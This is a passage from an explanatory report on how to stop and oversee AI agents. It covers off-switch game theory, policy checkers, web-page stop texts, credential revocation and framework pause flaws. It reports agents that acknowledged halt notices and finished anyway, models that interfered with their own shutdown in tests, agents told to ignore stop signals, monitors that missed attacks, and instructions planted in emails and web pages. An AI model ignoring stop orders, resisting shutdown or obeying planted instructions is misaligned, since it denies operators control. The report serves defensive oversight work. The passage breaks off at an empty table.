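This is better than switching off as long as e is below 6/14, or about 43%. Above that, the agent does best to switch itself off. It never gains from bypassing the person here, because acting without asking has a negative expected value.

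A more confident agent behaves differently:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of asking | Asking is best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | e is below 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | e is below 18% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never, though it ties with acting if e is 0 |

At 90%, an agent that expects the person to be wrong a fifth of the time would rather bypass the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also prove that if the agent is certain about the action's value, any chance of a human mistake removes the reason to defer. Sometimes the agent would be right not to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should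 not offer the child an off switch.

People don't err at a fixed rate, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If a reviewer approves everything, asking is worth the same as acting without asking, which is −2 in the first example.

Making an agent less certain would make it defer more but also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between the agent's uncertainty and the person's irrationality. The original game has only one round, and the person's decision is the only source of information. If the agent could learn the action's value another way, it might gain by disabling the switch, learning the value and then deciding.

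### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns from experience might learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose a developer trains a refund agent by rewarding closed cases, and staff interrupt it whenever it handles a large refund. The agent may learn to favor small refunds because large ones often end without a reward.

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong modelled this problem by treating an interruption as something that temporarily forces the agent to behave differently. "Off-policy" learning methods, such as Q-learning, can estimate the value of one way of behaving from experience of another. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result, these methods can still learn the best behaviour as if nobody had interfered, provided that the frequency of interruptions stays within certain limits. "On-policy" methods estimate the value of what the agent actually does, interruptions included,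 so interruptions are more likely to distort what they learn. The result concerns what an agent learns, and an agent that has learned the best behaviour without distortion could still have a reason to disable its switch. The off-switch game addresses that question.

Agents built on language models fit these theories only loosely. A language model produces text without being given a table of payoffs and probabilities. It may ask for approval because its training or prompt encouraged asking, regardless of the expected value. The game also assumes that the agent wants what is good for the person, which is what an operator would like to establish. Developers often train language models with methods that are mostly on-policy, so Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee doesn't directly apply. However, the model's parameters usually stay fixed while an agent is deployed, so stopping the refund agent doesn't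 change the model unless the developer later trains it on that run.

Even if the agent never does this calculation, the company can use it to decide when the enforcement point should require a person's approval. With an estimate of how often reviewers are wrong, the company could tell whether an approval step is worth having.

### A stop that is always available

In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) consider how an agent's behaviour changes over many actions. Their rule allows an action only if the agent's observed capacity to act correctly exceeds an estimate of hidden risk by a safety margin. The estimate covers drift in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and sequences of actions that look harmless one at a time. An automatic controller may tighten the system's thresholds, leave them alone or stop the system, but it may never loosen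 the thresholds.

Marín and Chaudhary prove that from any acceptable starting point, the controller can keep the system in an acceptable condition forever. The proof relies on the controller stopping the system whenever it is about to leave the acceptable region, because they count every stopped state as acceptable. They call the theorem "deliberately weak". To keep the agent running acceptably without the stop, the controller would have to tighten its thresholds fast enough to offset the drift. They leave testing whether it can do so to later work.

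One practical problem with the definition is that it assumes a stop takes effect at once, whereas a real agent keeps acting while the problem is detected, a decision is made and the stop command reaches it. Marín and Chaudhary try to give advance warning by projecting the recent trend in a health score forward. A score of 0.6 that falls by 0.017 a second would reach zero in about 35 seconds. That is enough time for software to stop the agent, but not for an employee who needs five minutes to decide.

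The warning can also come too late. The score is a weighted average, with weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for fairness and 0.2 for stability. If safety is at −0.1, which is already a violation, and the other two are at 0.8, the score is still a healthy-looking 0.35. Marín and Chaudhary call the resulting estimate conservative, but it can put the crossing later than it happens, which is a dangerous error. Their system also checks each constraint separately, and an operator should rely on those checks for stopping.

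The second problem is that a stopped system is not always in a safe state. The model doesn't cover what happens after a stop and leaves recovery to people. If an agent controlled a hospital's ventilation, the system would count as acceptable under the theorem from the moment it stopped, even if the fans stopped too. The guarantee is useful there only if engineers have built a backup that keeps the air moving without the agent.

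## Experiments on checking agents' actions

In Wu and Gong's experiment, their checker, Sentinel, misjudged 42 of 599 runs even though they gave it complete facts. The implications for a real office depend on how the test worked and how often agents there would break the rules.

### The PhantomPolicy test

PhantomPolicy, Wu and Gong's benchmark, has 120 requests to an office assistant in an invented company with 30 contacts and 40 documents. If carried out as worded, 60 of the requests break company policy and the other 60 do not. Each violation has a safe counterpart that calls for the same kind of action with a permitted recipient or document. The violations fall into eight categories, such as sharing a folder that contains one restricted file, or writing to someone whose contract has ended. Nothing the agent can read shows whether a request breaks policy. For example, the company has three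 contacts called John Chen: an outside lawyer, another outside lawyer who no longer works for it, and an employee in legal operations.

Five models, none of them still current, each worked through all 120 cases. Two were Anthropic's (Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and three were OpenAI's (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5 mini). The prompt told them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which Wu and Gong acknowledge probably led to more violations. People then read all 600 runs and labelled what the agent had done. They changed 32 of the original labels, because an agent sometimes avoided the violation in a risky case or committed one in a safe case.

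Without any check, 286 of the 300 risky runs broke policy, and so did 18 of the 300 safe ones. Every model broke policy in at least 90% of risky cases. Wu and Gong then put the company's general rules in the prompt, but not the facts about particular people and files. This took very little work and cut violations on risky cases to 122 of 300, though the rate varied a great deal by model. Sonnet 4.6 broke policy in 25% of risky cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

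A simple filter that saw only visible content and looked for things like dollar amounts and the word "salary" classified 68.8% of runs correctly. It was nearly always right when it blocked something, but it caught only 40% of violations. Wu and Gong say the filter doesn't represent commercial products. Sentinel classified 93.0% of runs correctly. It caught 267 of 304 violations and wrongly blocked 5 of 295 safe runs.

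Sentinel judged records of finished runs. Wu and Gong compared its verdicts on 2,975 tool calls and found that a live check would have given the same ones. But after a live refusal, the agent might find a permitted way to do the job, try a different recipient or give up. The test therefore measures how well Sentinel detects violations, but not how much work would get done with live checks.

The main results also count "clarify", Sentinel's request for the user to decide, as letting the action through. Ten of the 37 misses were "clarify" responses. If the user had refused every time, Sentinel would have stopped 91% of violations instead of 88%. The higher figure is optimistic, since the user who asked for the action often doesn't know that the file is restricted. The scoring of safe runs is less clear, because the paper describes a needless "clarify" as a false block in one passage and as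 a correct pass in the caption to the results. If the caption is right, the five false blocks don't include any needless questions.

Sentinel's catch rate also depended on the model it checked, from 94% for GPT-5.4 nano to 74% for Sonnet 4.6, which accounted for 16 of the 37 misses. Sonnet broke policy in eight of the safe cases, more than any other model, and the invariants often didn't cover what models did in such cases. A company that replaces the model inside its agent may therefore catch a smaller share of violations, even if the checker stays the same.

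### When violations are rare

Half of PhantomPolicy's cases are violations. Suppose that in a real office only one action in 1,000 is, and that Sentinel's error rates stay the same. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are violations and 99,900 are permitted:

violations caught = 100 × 267/304 ≈ 88

violations missed = 100 × 37/304 ≈ 12

false blocks = 99,900 × 5/295 ≈ 1,690

Only 88 of about 1,780 blocks, or 5%, are correct, compared with 98% in the benchmark. The checker is the same in both calculations, and only the mix of actions differs.

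False blocks may well be rarer in real use. Wu and Gong built the safe cases to look like violations, and most office email doesn't. They also scored whole runs, which averaged between two and three tool calls, so the rate per action should be lower. But five false blocks are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55% to 3.9%. The table shows how much the rate matters, assuming that Sentinel still catches 88 violations.

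| False-block rate | Where the figure comes from | False blocks in 100,000 actions | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17% | A tenth of the measured rate | 170 | 34% |
| 0.55% | Low end of the interval | 550 | 14% |
| 1.7% | Measured rate | 1,690 | 5% |
| 3.9% | High end of the interval | 3,900 | 2% |

Some monitors do far worse. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which general-purpose monitoring rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks on one benchmark but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. If one run in every 1,000 were an attack, the rules would raise more than 400 false alarms for each attack they caught.

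These numbers are a reason not to let every block trigger the kill switch. At Sentinel's measured rates, the agent would halt about once every 56 actions. A refund agent that takes two actions a second would stop about every 28 seconds, nearly always for no good reason, and staff would soon disable the kill switch. Refusing a single action is much less disruptive and already prevents the violation. Halting the agent as well is useful only if the block is a sign that the agent itself has gone wrong, and one refused email is weak evidence of that.

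Several blocks on different actions in a short time are better evidence than a single block. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would happen about five times in a million. But Sentinel always gives the same verdict on the same input, so if an agent retries a wrongly refused email twice, the three false blocks are no more informative than the first. One wrong record, such as a customer marked as inactive, can also cause a series of false blocks. It makes sense for a series of blocks to pause the agent until a person has reviewed them.

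A single block could still justify a halt if the rule that triggered it almost never blocks an action by mistake. To find such rules, a company has to measure each rule's false-positive rate separately.

### What happens after a refusal

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, did this for an airline's customer-service agent. Their checks ran live, so the agent had to handle refusals. The tasks come from τ²-bench, a widely used set of simulated service conversations. The airline's booking software will cancel any reservation on request, even when this violates policy. With GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model, 78% of failed tasks ended with wrong records and no error message.

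Reddy and colleagues added four "gates", small programs that read the booking record before a change and block the change if it breaks a written rule. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat of the test with 15 fresh attempts per task showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. With GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they didn't repeat that test, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

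Checks rarely increase the number of completed tasks. This one did because a task counted as completed only if the agent left the right records, so a forbidden cancellation failed the task as well as breaking the policy. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked an action.

Some gates were better than others. Reddy and colleagues counted a refusal as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution included the refused call. They also tested a fifth gate, on basic-economy fares, but left it out of the main set.

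| Gate | Refusals | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Has the agent read the record it is changing? | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Does the change respect the baggage allowance? | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Does the change respect basic-economy rules? | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Is the number of passengers unchanged? | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Overall, 80% of refusals were right, but the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Only the cancellation gate looks like a candidate for triggering a halt, but its perfect record comes from tasks where forbidden cancellations were common. When Reddy and colleagues removed any one of the other four gates from the full set of five, the success rate rose by three to six points, even when they removed the passenger gate, which never made a mistake. The increases may be due to chance, but a correct refusal can also leave the agent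 unable to finish. In one task the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times.

In another task, a customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this correctly in 16 of 16 attempts with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The gates made the difference because they checked the booking, not the customer's story. Putting the rule in the prompt would not have helped an agent that believed the lie.

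Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on a single set of tasks, so new tasks might reveal more mistakes. If a gate crashes, it also lets the action through. In a retail version of the benchmark, where the shop's own software already rejects forbidden changes, the gates brought no benefit. A company that can build a simple rule into its booking software should probably do that first.

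The message an agent receives after a refusal greatly affects what it does next. Zheng and colleagues refused actions that had become unsafe and recorded how four small open models responded. The models tried the unsafe action again 48% of the time when they were told only that the record had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of it. When the message named the condition that had failed and gave its current value, they did so 1.6% of the time. Some of the airline agent's improvement may likewise come from its gates' explanations. Clear messages should also make repeated blocks more informative, because fewer of them will come from an agent that didn't understand the first.

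### What checks cost in work and time

More often, experiments find that agents complete fewer tasks when their actions are checked. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tested handwritten rules on agents that run code, control a simulated household robot or drive a simulated car. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet. Without the rules, the robot carried out 79% of the dangerous instructions in the worst of ten hazard categories. With them, it carried out none in any category, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the rules took one to three milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average.

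Wang and colleagues report that the rules intercepted over 90% of unsafe code. This high catch rate is not surprising, because they wrote the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of each risk. The researchers inspected the 333 programs that the rules flagged and let 58 run as harmless. Rules that OpenAI's o1 language model wrote from a tenth of the cases caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. The model tended to protect only the sensitive files that its examples named. For the robot, it turned a vague instruction about spills into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot watering a plant.

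*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) goes further by having a model translate the written policy into rules at the start of a conversation. A harness then uses the rules to check an in-car assistant. Suppose the policy says that when the air conditioning goes on, any window open more than 20% must close. The driver asks for air conditioning, and the four windows are open 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%. The harness works out that two windows have to close and gives the model the exact tool calls it left out. Supplying the missing calls deals with rules that require an action, which refusals alone handle badly. The harness also simulates the model's proposed actions. If a draft turned on the air conditioning and opened every window halfway, the harness would send it back.

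The results were modest. In a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each, the assistant succeeded in 67% of single attempts, against 60% for the organisers' baseline. It completed 24 tasks at least once, compared with 20 for the baseline, but only 16 in all three attempts, compared with 15. The baseline was a separate agent, not the same one with the checks turned off, so the differences may have other causes too. The harness did best where code could look up the answer, such as whether an identifier had appeared in an earlier result, and worst where the assistant had to judge whether to ask the driver a question. It cannot help when no compiled rule covers the task.

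Each turn took 19.2 seconds, compared with 3.2 for the baseline, and each attempt used 362,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compared with 82,000. Most of the extra time is presumably spent on language models drafting, reviewing and revising each reply. Evaluating a written rule adds very little delay, but a check that repeatedly calls a model can make the agent several times slower.

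*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on attacks, which were not the main subject of the earlier tests. It tested a checker against instructions planted in material the agent reads, such as emails and web pages. A language model proposed the rules, a solver searched for combinations of facts under which the rules would break a fixed security condition, and people reviewed the result. While the agent runs, a model fills in some of the facts, such as whether an address came from the user or from an untrusted page, and the fixed rules determine the verdict. The verdict can still be wrong if the model gets a fact wrong.

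Zhang and colleagues ran four agent models on two benchmarks. On AgentDyn, the harder one, attacks succeeded 4% to 11% of the time without a defence and at most 0.7% of the time with ActGov. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded with ActGov. An agent using Qwen3.6-flash completed two thirds of its ordinary tasks on AgentDyn with or without ActGov, while one using DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 77% to 60%. On AgentDojo, ActGov lowered task completion by 4 to 14 percentage points across the four models. Two rival defences let through no attacks on AgentDyn, but the agents they protected completed no tasks in these runs.

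The DeepSeek figures also show the base-rate problem. If attackers target one task in 1,000, the checker prevents about 8 successful attacks per 100,000 tasks and leaves about 16,700 ordinary tasks undone. That is a very poor trade-off for an agent that only drafts replies, but it might be acceptable for one that could empty the company's bank account.

The losses were much larger on unfamiliar work. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell to 10%. No attacks succeeded, because the rules blocked most of what they didn't cover. A company that buys a ready-made set of rules should expect similar results until it has adapted them to its own tools and tasks.

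### Missing and outdated facts

In the main PhantomPolicy test, Sentinel had all the information it needed. Wu and Gong also tested it after randomly deleting people and documents from its records, with 50 trials at each level of deletion. With 90% of the entries left, Sentinel caught 87% of violations on average, with individual trials ranging from 65% to 100%. With half left, it caught 52%. These figures are not directly comparable with the main results, because this test used different scoring, under which Sentinel caught every violation when the records were complete.

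False blocks stayed at zero throughout because, when a fact was missing, Sentinel let the action through or asked the user, and neither counts as a block. A company that watched only for complaints about false blocks would therefore not notice that its twin was losing data.

Some facts mattered much more than others. Deleting the single best-connected outside contact cut Sentinel's catch rate by 23 points, while 8 of the 26 people and documents that Wu and Gong called critical could be deleted with no effect. Removing every scope label (external, team, internal or restricted) reduced the catch rate to 40%. A company with limited time should therefore start with scope labels and its best-connected outside contacts.

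Wu and Gong deleted facts but didn't falsify any. Zheng and colleagues used a database and 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, to study facts that go out of date. In their scripted tests, another program changed something just before the agent's action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless.

When a separate system checked the agent's permission and someone revoked it between the check and the action, the action still went through. This made 9.1% of all actions in the test unsafe, which equals one of its eleven conditions failing every time. A check that used a stored copy of the permissions also missed revocations. However, the researchers had deliberately timed the changes to fall between the check and the action. When changes came at random times, at most 0.5% of actions were unsafe with the separate permission check.

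One remedy is to give each record a version number that goes up with every change, and to refuse the action if the number has changed since the agent read the record. This stopped every unsafe action in the scripted test, but it also blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a change. Rechecking the actual conditions at the moment of the action stopped the same unsafe actions, blocked none of the safe ones, and took a fifth of a millisecond. A checker should also take its facts from the records and never from the agent. When the version check relied on the number that the model reported, 4.9% of actions were unsafe, because some models copied it wrongly.

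Shared budgets cause a similar problem. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, ran 256 simultaneous transfers against a budget with room for 50. About 80 went through when the check and the payment were separate steps, and exactly 50 did when the software combined them into one step.

Peng and Wu also tested requests that wait for a manager's approval. Repeating the check after the manager approves prevents overspending, but in this test every approved transfer failed because another transfer had used up the money in the meantime. Reserving the money when the request goes to the manager kept every approval valid. For a refund desk with a daily limit, reserving the money would be worth the extra engineering.

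Both studies used scripted workloads, and Peng and Wu's used no language model. They show how outdated facts cause errors and which repairs work inside one database. No published experiment seems to have run a complete compliance twin on lagging records from several systems. The refund desk, whose payment records arrive late, would need such a test.

### Unwritten rules, new attacks and long use

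Every checker in these experiments enforces the rules it has. According to *PolicyBank* (2026), systems of this kind all assume that the written policy is complete and correct, so they enforce it as written, including any gaps. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of gaps with five hazards that their rules didn't mention. In one, a file becomes needed again just before the agent deletes it, and in another, an approval expires just before the agent uses it. The precise check on conditions let all five through in every trial.

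The cruder version check stopped three of the five because it blocks an action after any change in the record, even one nobody had thought of as a danger. This is some reason to use both. A company could rely on precise conditions for routine actions and add the version check for the few it can't undo, where a needless refusal does little harm by comparison.

All the users in PhantomPolicy act in good faith, so it doesn't test attacks. ActGov was tested on attacks it had not seen before, but they came from the same benchmarks as the ones used to develop its rules, and they didn't change in response to the defence. Real attackers can study a defence and adjust to it, so they would probably succeed more often than the zero rate measured on this fixed set of attacks.

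None of these tests lasted long. Reddy and colleagues repeated the same 50 tasks with new random seeds, and PhantomPolicy started every case from scratch. The tests therefore don't show the effects of months of use, during which staff change jobs, documents lose their labels, and the company adds rules and replaces its models. People who see nineteen false blocks for every correct one may also start approving exceptions without reading them.

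A company can collect some of this evidence itself by recording the checker's verdicts and having people review a sample. False blocks are easy to find because they are all among the blocked actions, but missed violations are mixed in with the allowed ones. At Sentinel's measured rates, if one action in 1,000 is a violation, a reviewer checking allowed actions at random would read about 8,000 for every missed violation.

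## Experiments on halting agents

A shop cannot directly halt a stranger's agent that is collecting customer details from its website, but it can change what the agent reads. KillBench, the benchmark from *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tests whether such changes can stop an agent. Lee, Kim and Park first posted the paper in November 2025 and revised it in 2026.

### A stop notice on a web page

KillBench tests web agents on 550 harmful prompts in eight scenarios, including harassment, misinformation and collecting personal data. The agents come in four configurations: a standard agent, one that also uses images of the page, one told to ignore stop signals, and one whose model lacks the usual safety training. GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 each ran the first three configurations, and a modified Qwen model ran the fourth, making 13 combinations of model and configuration.

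The second page each agent opened contained one of four kinds of stop text. One was an instruction to stop written by a person, and another was a legal notice forbidding automated access. The third came from an automated search in which a language model drafted candidates and a program picked the one that worked best across many agents. The fourth was a nearly meaningless string of characters that an algorithm had tuned to make a small open model refuse.

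Some models refuse harmful work without any stop text, so the benchmark's main measure leaves out runs in which the agent had already refused. When the page had no stop text, GPT-5.2 completed 38% of the harmful prompts and Gemma 4 completed 99.5%. A run counts as halted only if the agent refuses within one step of meeting the text and then does nothing more towards its task. In one combination, GPT-5.2 refused 138 of the 550 prompts at the outset, and about 398 of the other 412 runs (97%) stopped on meeting the handwritten instruction.

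The table averages this measure over the 13 combinations. Its last two columns cover only GPT-5.2 and show the share of all harmful runs that each text halted and the share of 250 harmless tasks that agents still finished.

| Stop text | Mean share halted | Harmful runs halted, GPT-5.2 | Harmless tasks finished, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.7% |
| Chosen by automated search | 47.1% | 50.0% | 22.0% |
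| Handwritten instruction | 46.3% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Tuned character string | 3.7% | 6.1% | 48.4% |

Halting rates varied widely around the averages. The text from the automated search halted 98.1% of Grok-4.3 agents that used images, the highest rate for any combination. Across all four texts, GPT-5.2 agents halted 46% of the time and Gemma 4 agents 9%. Among agents ordered to disregard stop signals, no text halted more than 16.4% on average. A shop can't tell which of these rates applies to an agent it encounters, because it doesn't know the agent's model or orders.

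The legal notice halted 73% of standard GPT-5.2 agents but only 0.2% of those without safety training. It seems to work by appealing to a respect for the law learned in safety training, so it is weakest against the agents a defender has most reason to fear. The text from the automated search still halted 39% of the agents without safety training, so halting an agent doesn't always depend on that training.

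### Why this is not yet a usable switch

The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. With the least disruptive of the effective texts, GPT-5.2 finished 22.0% of its harmless tasks, compared with 78.7% when no text was present. The handwritten instruction and the legal notice disrupted almost all harmless work.

The trade-off is worse when malicious agents are rare. Suppose 100,000 agents visit a site, one in 1,000 of them is malicious, and all of them meet the text from the automated search:

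malicious agents halted = 100 × 50.0% ≈ 50

harmless tasks lost = 99,900 × (78.7% − 22.0%) ≈ 56,600

The site would lose more than 1,100 harmless tasks for each malicious agent it halted. An ordinary kill switch doesn't distinguish good agents from bad ones either, but someone chooses which agent to halt and when. Text on a web page halts agents because they read it, whatever their task.

Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only where harm is concentrated, such as account settings, payment pages and bulk exports. This would spare agents that only compare products, but not agents that buy them for their owners. They also want to find texts that stop an agent only if its task is illegitimate. The automated search is a partial step towards this, because it favours texts that lead the model to classify its task as improper, but it still disrupted most harmless work.

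The halting rates are probably higher than they would be on a real site. The experiment put the text where every agent would encounter it, while a real agent might never open the page or might read it in a form that leaves the text out. If half the malicious agents encountered the text and 47% of those halted, about 24% of all malicious agents would halt. The researchers also ran each combination only once, so the results don't show how much the rates vary from run to run. They tested only web agents and used a single model for the harmless tasks. They didn't score whether the harm took place, so an agent could have done some damage before it halted.

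### Asking your own agent to stop

A company that runs its own agent can put a request to halt into the conversation, but the agent may still carry on. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, agents performed a read-only health check on a server, looking up details such as disk space and memory. After the first or second command, they received a notice to halt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept going in all 40 trials, running about two and a half more commands on average. Neither model mentioned the notice when it was part of a command's output, but both acknowledged it every time it arrived as a message in the conversation, then finished the job anyway.

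Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials of the same task. These models are old and newer ones may behave differently, but the gap between them is a reason to test each model separately. Compliance at the start of a task is also a poor guide to compliance later. GPT-4o mini withdrew in all 20 trials when a notice barred it from a server before it had begun, but it never stopped once it had started work.

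Some models have also interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Shutdown should therefore not depend on the agent's consent, even though an agent in the off-switch game would consent under certain conditions.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* also tested a way to stop agents that doesn't depend on their cooperation. A small program read every tool result and ended the agent's loop as soon as a halt notice appeared. It stopped all 120 runs, across six models. Without it, the agents stopped in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which were Gemini runs, and took 195 further actions in total. The program's result was expected, because it ends the loop regardless of what the model chooses. The trial shows that it worked with six models' ways of calling tools and never fired in 60 runs without a notice.

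This stop covers only the loop it surrounds, and the trial used mock tools. The stop also lets anyone who can insert a halt notice into a tool's output shut down the agent. An operator could prevent this by sending the halt order through a separate channel that outsiders can't write to.

### Pauses that don't pause everything

Developers often rely on the stop commands in agent frameworks, which also sit outside the model. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks with small scripted programs and no language model, so any failure came from the framework.

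Suppose the refund agent proposes a $600 refund that needs a manager's approval and, in the same step, an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. The manager sees that the run has paused and rejects the refund, but the framework paused only the refund and has already sent the email. Khan found this fault in all five frameworks that offer approval before an action. The sixth, CrewAI, collects human feedback only after the tool has run.

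In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, one of the frameworks, the fault affected only actions that shared a step with the approval request. All 577 of these actions ran during the pause, and none of the 694 later actions did. A developer can therefore avoid the problem in LangGraph by giving the approval request its own step.

It is less clear how often this would happen in practice. In tasks written to invite such combinations, GPT-4o proposed them 14% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4% of the time. When live models drove real frameworks, an action got through in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault didn't appear. But nothing guarantees that they always will, and a company could expose the fault by changing its model or prompt, even if the framework stayed the same.

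Cancelling a run had a similar problem, because in all five Python frameworks a tool running on a separate thread could finish its work after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Timeouts varied more. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the overdue action had taken effect, while OpenAI's Agents SDK did not allow its own timeout to be set on a tool it couldn't interrupt. The SDK's approach is the better design, because the developer learns about the limitation before an emergency.

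Khan's fix is an enforcement point outside the framework. It holds every action during a pause, discards rejected actions and refuses late actions from a cancelled run. In the tests, it blocked every violation as long as every action went through it, and it added about a millisecond to each change the agent made.

### Revoked, but still working

Revoking a credential can fail in the same way, with a success message appearing while the agent keeps working. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system of 16 cloud machines to test this. Eight of them were gateways, which stood between the agent and its tools and kept their own copies of its permissions. Two relay servers each passed revocations to four gateways.

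The researchers then cut the link between one relay and its gateways. That relay still received and stored the revocation and reported success, but its four gateways never got it. Of 225 calls made afterwards, 112 went through and changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. No calls went through when the link was intact.

The proportion reflects how many calls the researchers had assigned to the gateways they cut off, so it does not measure how often such links fail. The experiment does show that a message confirming delivery is not evidence that the agent has lost access.

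A live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini gave a similar result. When every gateway enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation got no further than the relay, the agent made 344 calls and 145 changes over 20 runs. The agent apparently tended to stop when the gateways refused its calls, so an incomplete revocation left it with more access and made it more likely to continue. However, it completed few of its tasks in either condition, and a more capable agent might do more damage or try harder to find another route.

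A control panel should therefore not show "revoked" until every gateway has confirmed the change. Even that may not be enough, because an action can get through before the last confirmation arrives. Liu and colleagues checked eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Counting a revocation as successful once the relay had stored it gave the wrong answer in seven cases, and waiting for every gateway's confirmation gave the wrong answer in five. The answer was right in all eight only when the check also covered the affected files and databases.

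### How long a halt takes

These experiments count actions after a stop, but they don't report the time from the order to the last effect. One measurement in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* comes close to doing so. The tester interrupted an agent during a 30-second command. In all three runs, the screen reported an abort at once, but the command finished its work and the process exited about 30 seconds later. This was a small test of the author's own software, but an employee watching the screen would have believed the agent had stopped about half a minute before it did.

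A model should not be part of an emergency stop because it can respond too slowly. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) found that cloud models took a median of about four to six seconds to handle a robot command. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel four to six metres in that time, but one of their rules required the robot to stop when a person came within half a metre. Certified protective stops act within milliseconds.

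Compliance with the safety rules was a problem as well as speed. In text-only sessions of 100 commands, GPT-4o mini broke the rules up to 13 times, though Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke them rarely or never. Bajrami and colleagues suggest leaving fixed limits, such as stopping distances, to conventional monitors and using models for judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as not handing someone a knife blade first.

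*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) distinguishes the time needed to refuse a new command from the time needed to stop a drone already in the air. The software takes a median of 0.12 milliseconds to check a new command, but during managed missions it checks the drone's condition only about every two seconds. An emergency stop requested through the model takes at least one full model response, and cutting the motors takes two. A human pilot therefore held a radio switch that acted directly on the autopilot, and used it in flight.

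*Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) is a practitioner's demonstration of how easily a simple switch can go wrong. It describes four controls: an external off flag with a step limit, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval, and a breaker for repetitive behaviour. The agent, a short program with no language model, calls a dummy tool five times a second and never stops on its own. The first control checks the flag before every action and allows at most 50 steps. The step limit alone would end the loop after about ten seconds, even if nobody noticed it was running.

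The flag is less dependable. The example stores it in an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts, so another program normally couldn't change it for an agent that is already running. The example also lets the agent continue if the flag is missing, although the post recommends controls that fail closed. Hemingway suggests a shared database for real use, which would solve the first problem. The post presents the code, written with AI help, as an experiment. Neither the agent nor its costs are real, so the trials can't show how long a deployed agent would take to halt.

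No published experiment seems to have timed how long it takes to completely halt a working agent with sub-agents, queued jobs and outside services, or to cut an agent's network connection. OpenAI requires its staff to identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, but that rule doesn't show how quickly they respond. Monitoring may also miss attacks. Axios reports that across ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time.

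A company could measure its own delay by setting off a harmless fault without warning the staff on call. It would record when the fault began, when the alarm sounded, when someone gave the stop order and when the last action took effect. For the refund agent, the time of the last action has to come from the bank's records, which include queued payments.

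## The record of stop systems in industry and electronic trading

Safety engineers treat the emergency stop, the red button on a machine, as a backup. *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a guide from the distributor The Motor Control Warehouse, calls it a "complementary protective measure" rather than a primary way of reducing risk. The button helps only if somebody notices the danger and reaches it in time.

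A safety instrumented system acts without waiting for a person. A sensor measures a quantity such as reactor pressure, a logic solver compares the reading with a limit, and a final element, often a valve, acts on the result. Engineers keep these parts separate from the plant's ordinary controls, so that a fault in those controls doesn't also disable the protection. They also decide on the safe state in advance. If that state is a closed feed valve, they can use air pressure to hold the valve open against a spring, so that the spring closes it if the air supply fails.

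### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises. The table's last column gives a rough equivalent for the refund agent.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Valid as an emergency stop? | Equivalent for the refund agent |
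|---|---|---|---|
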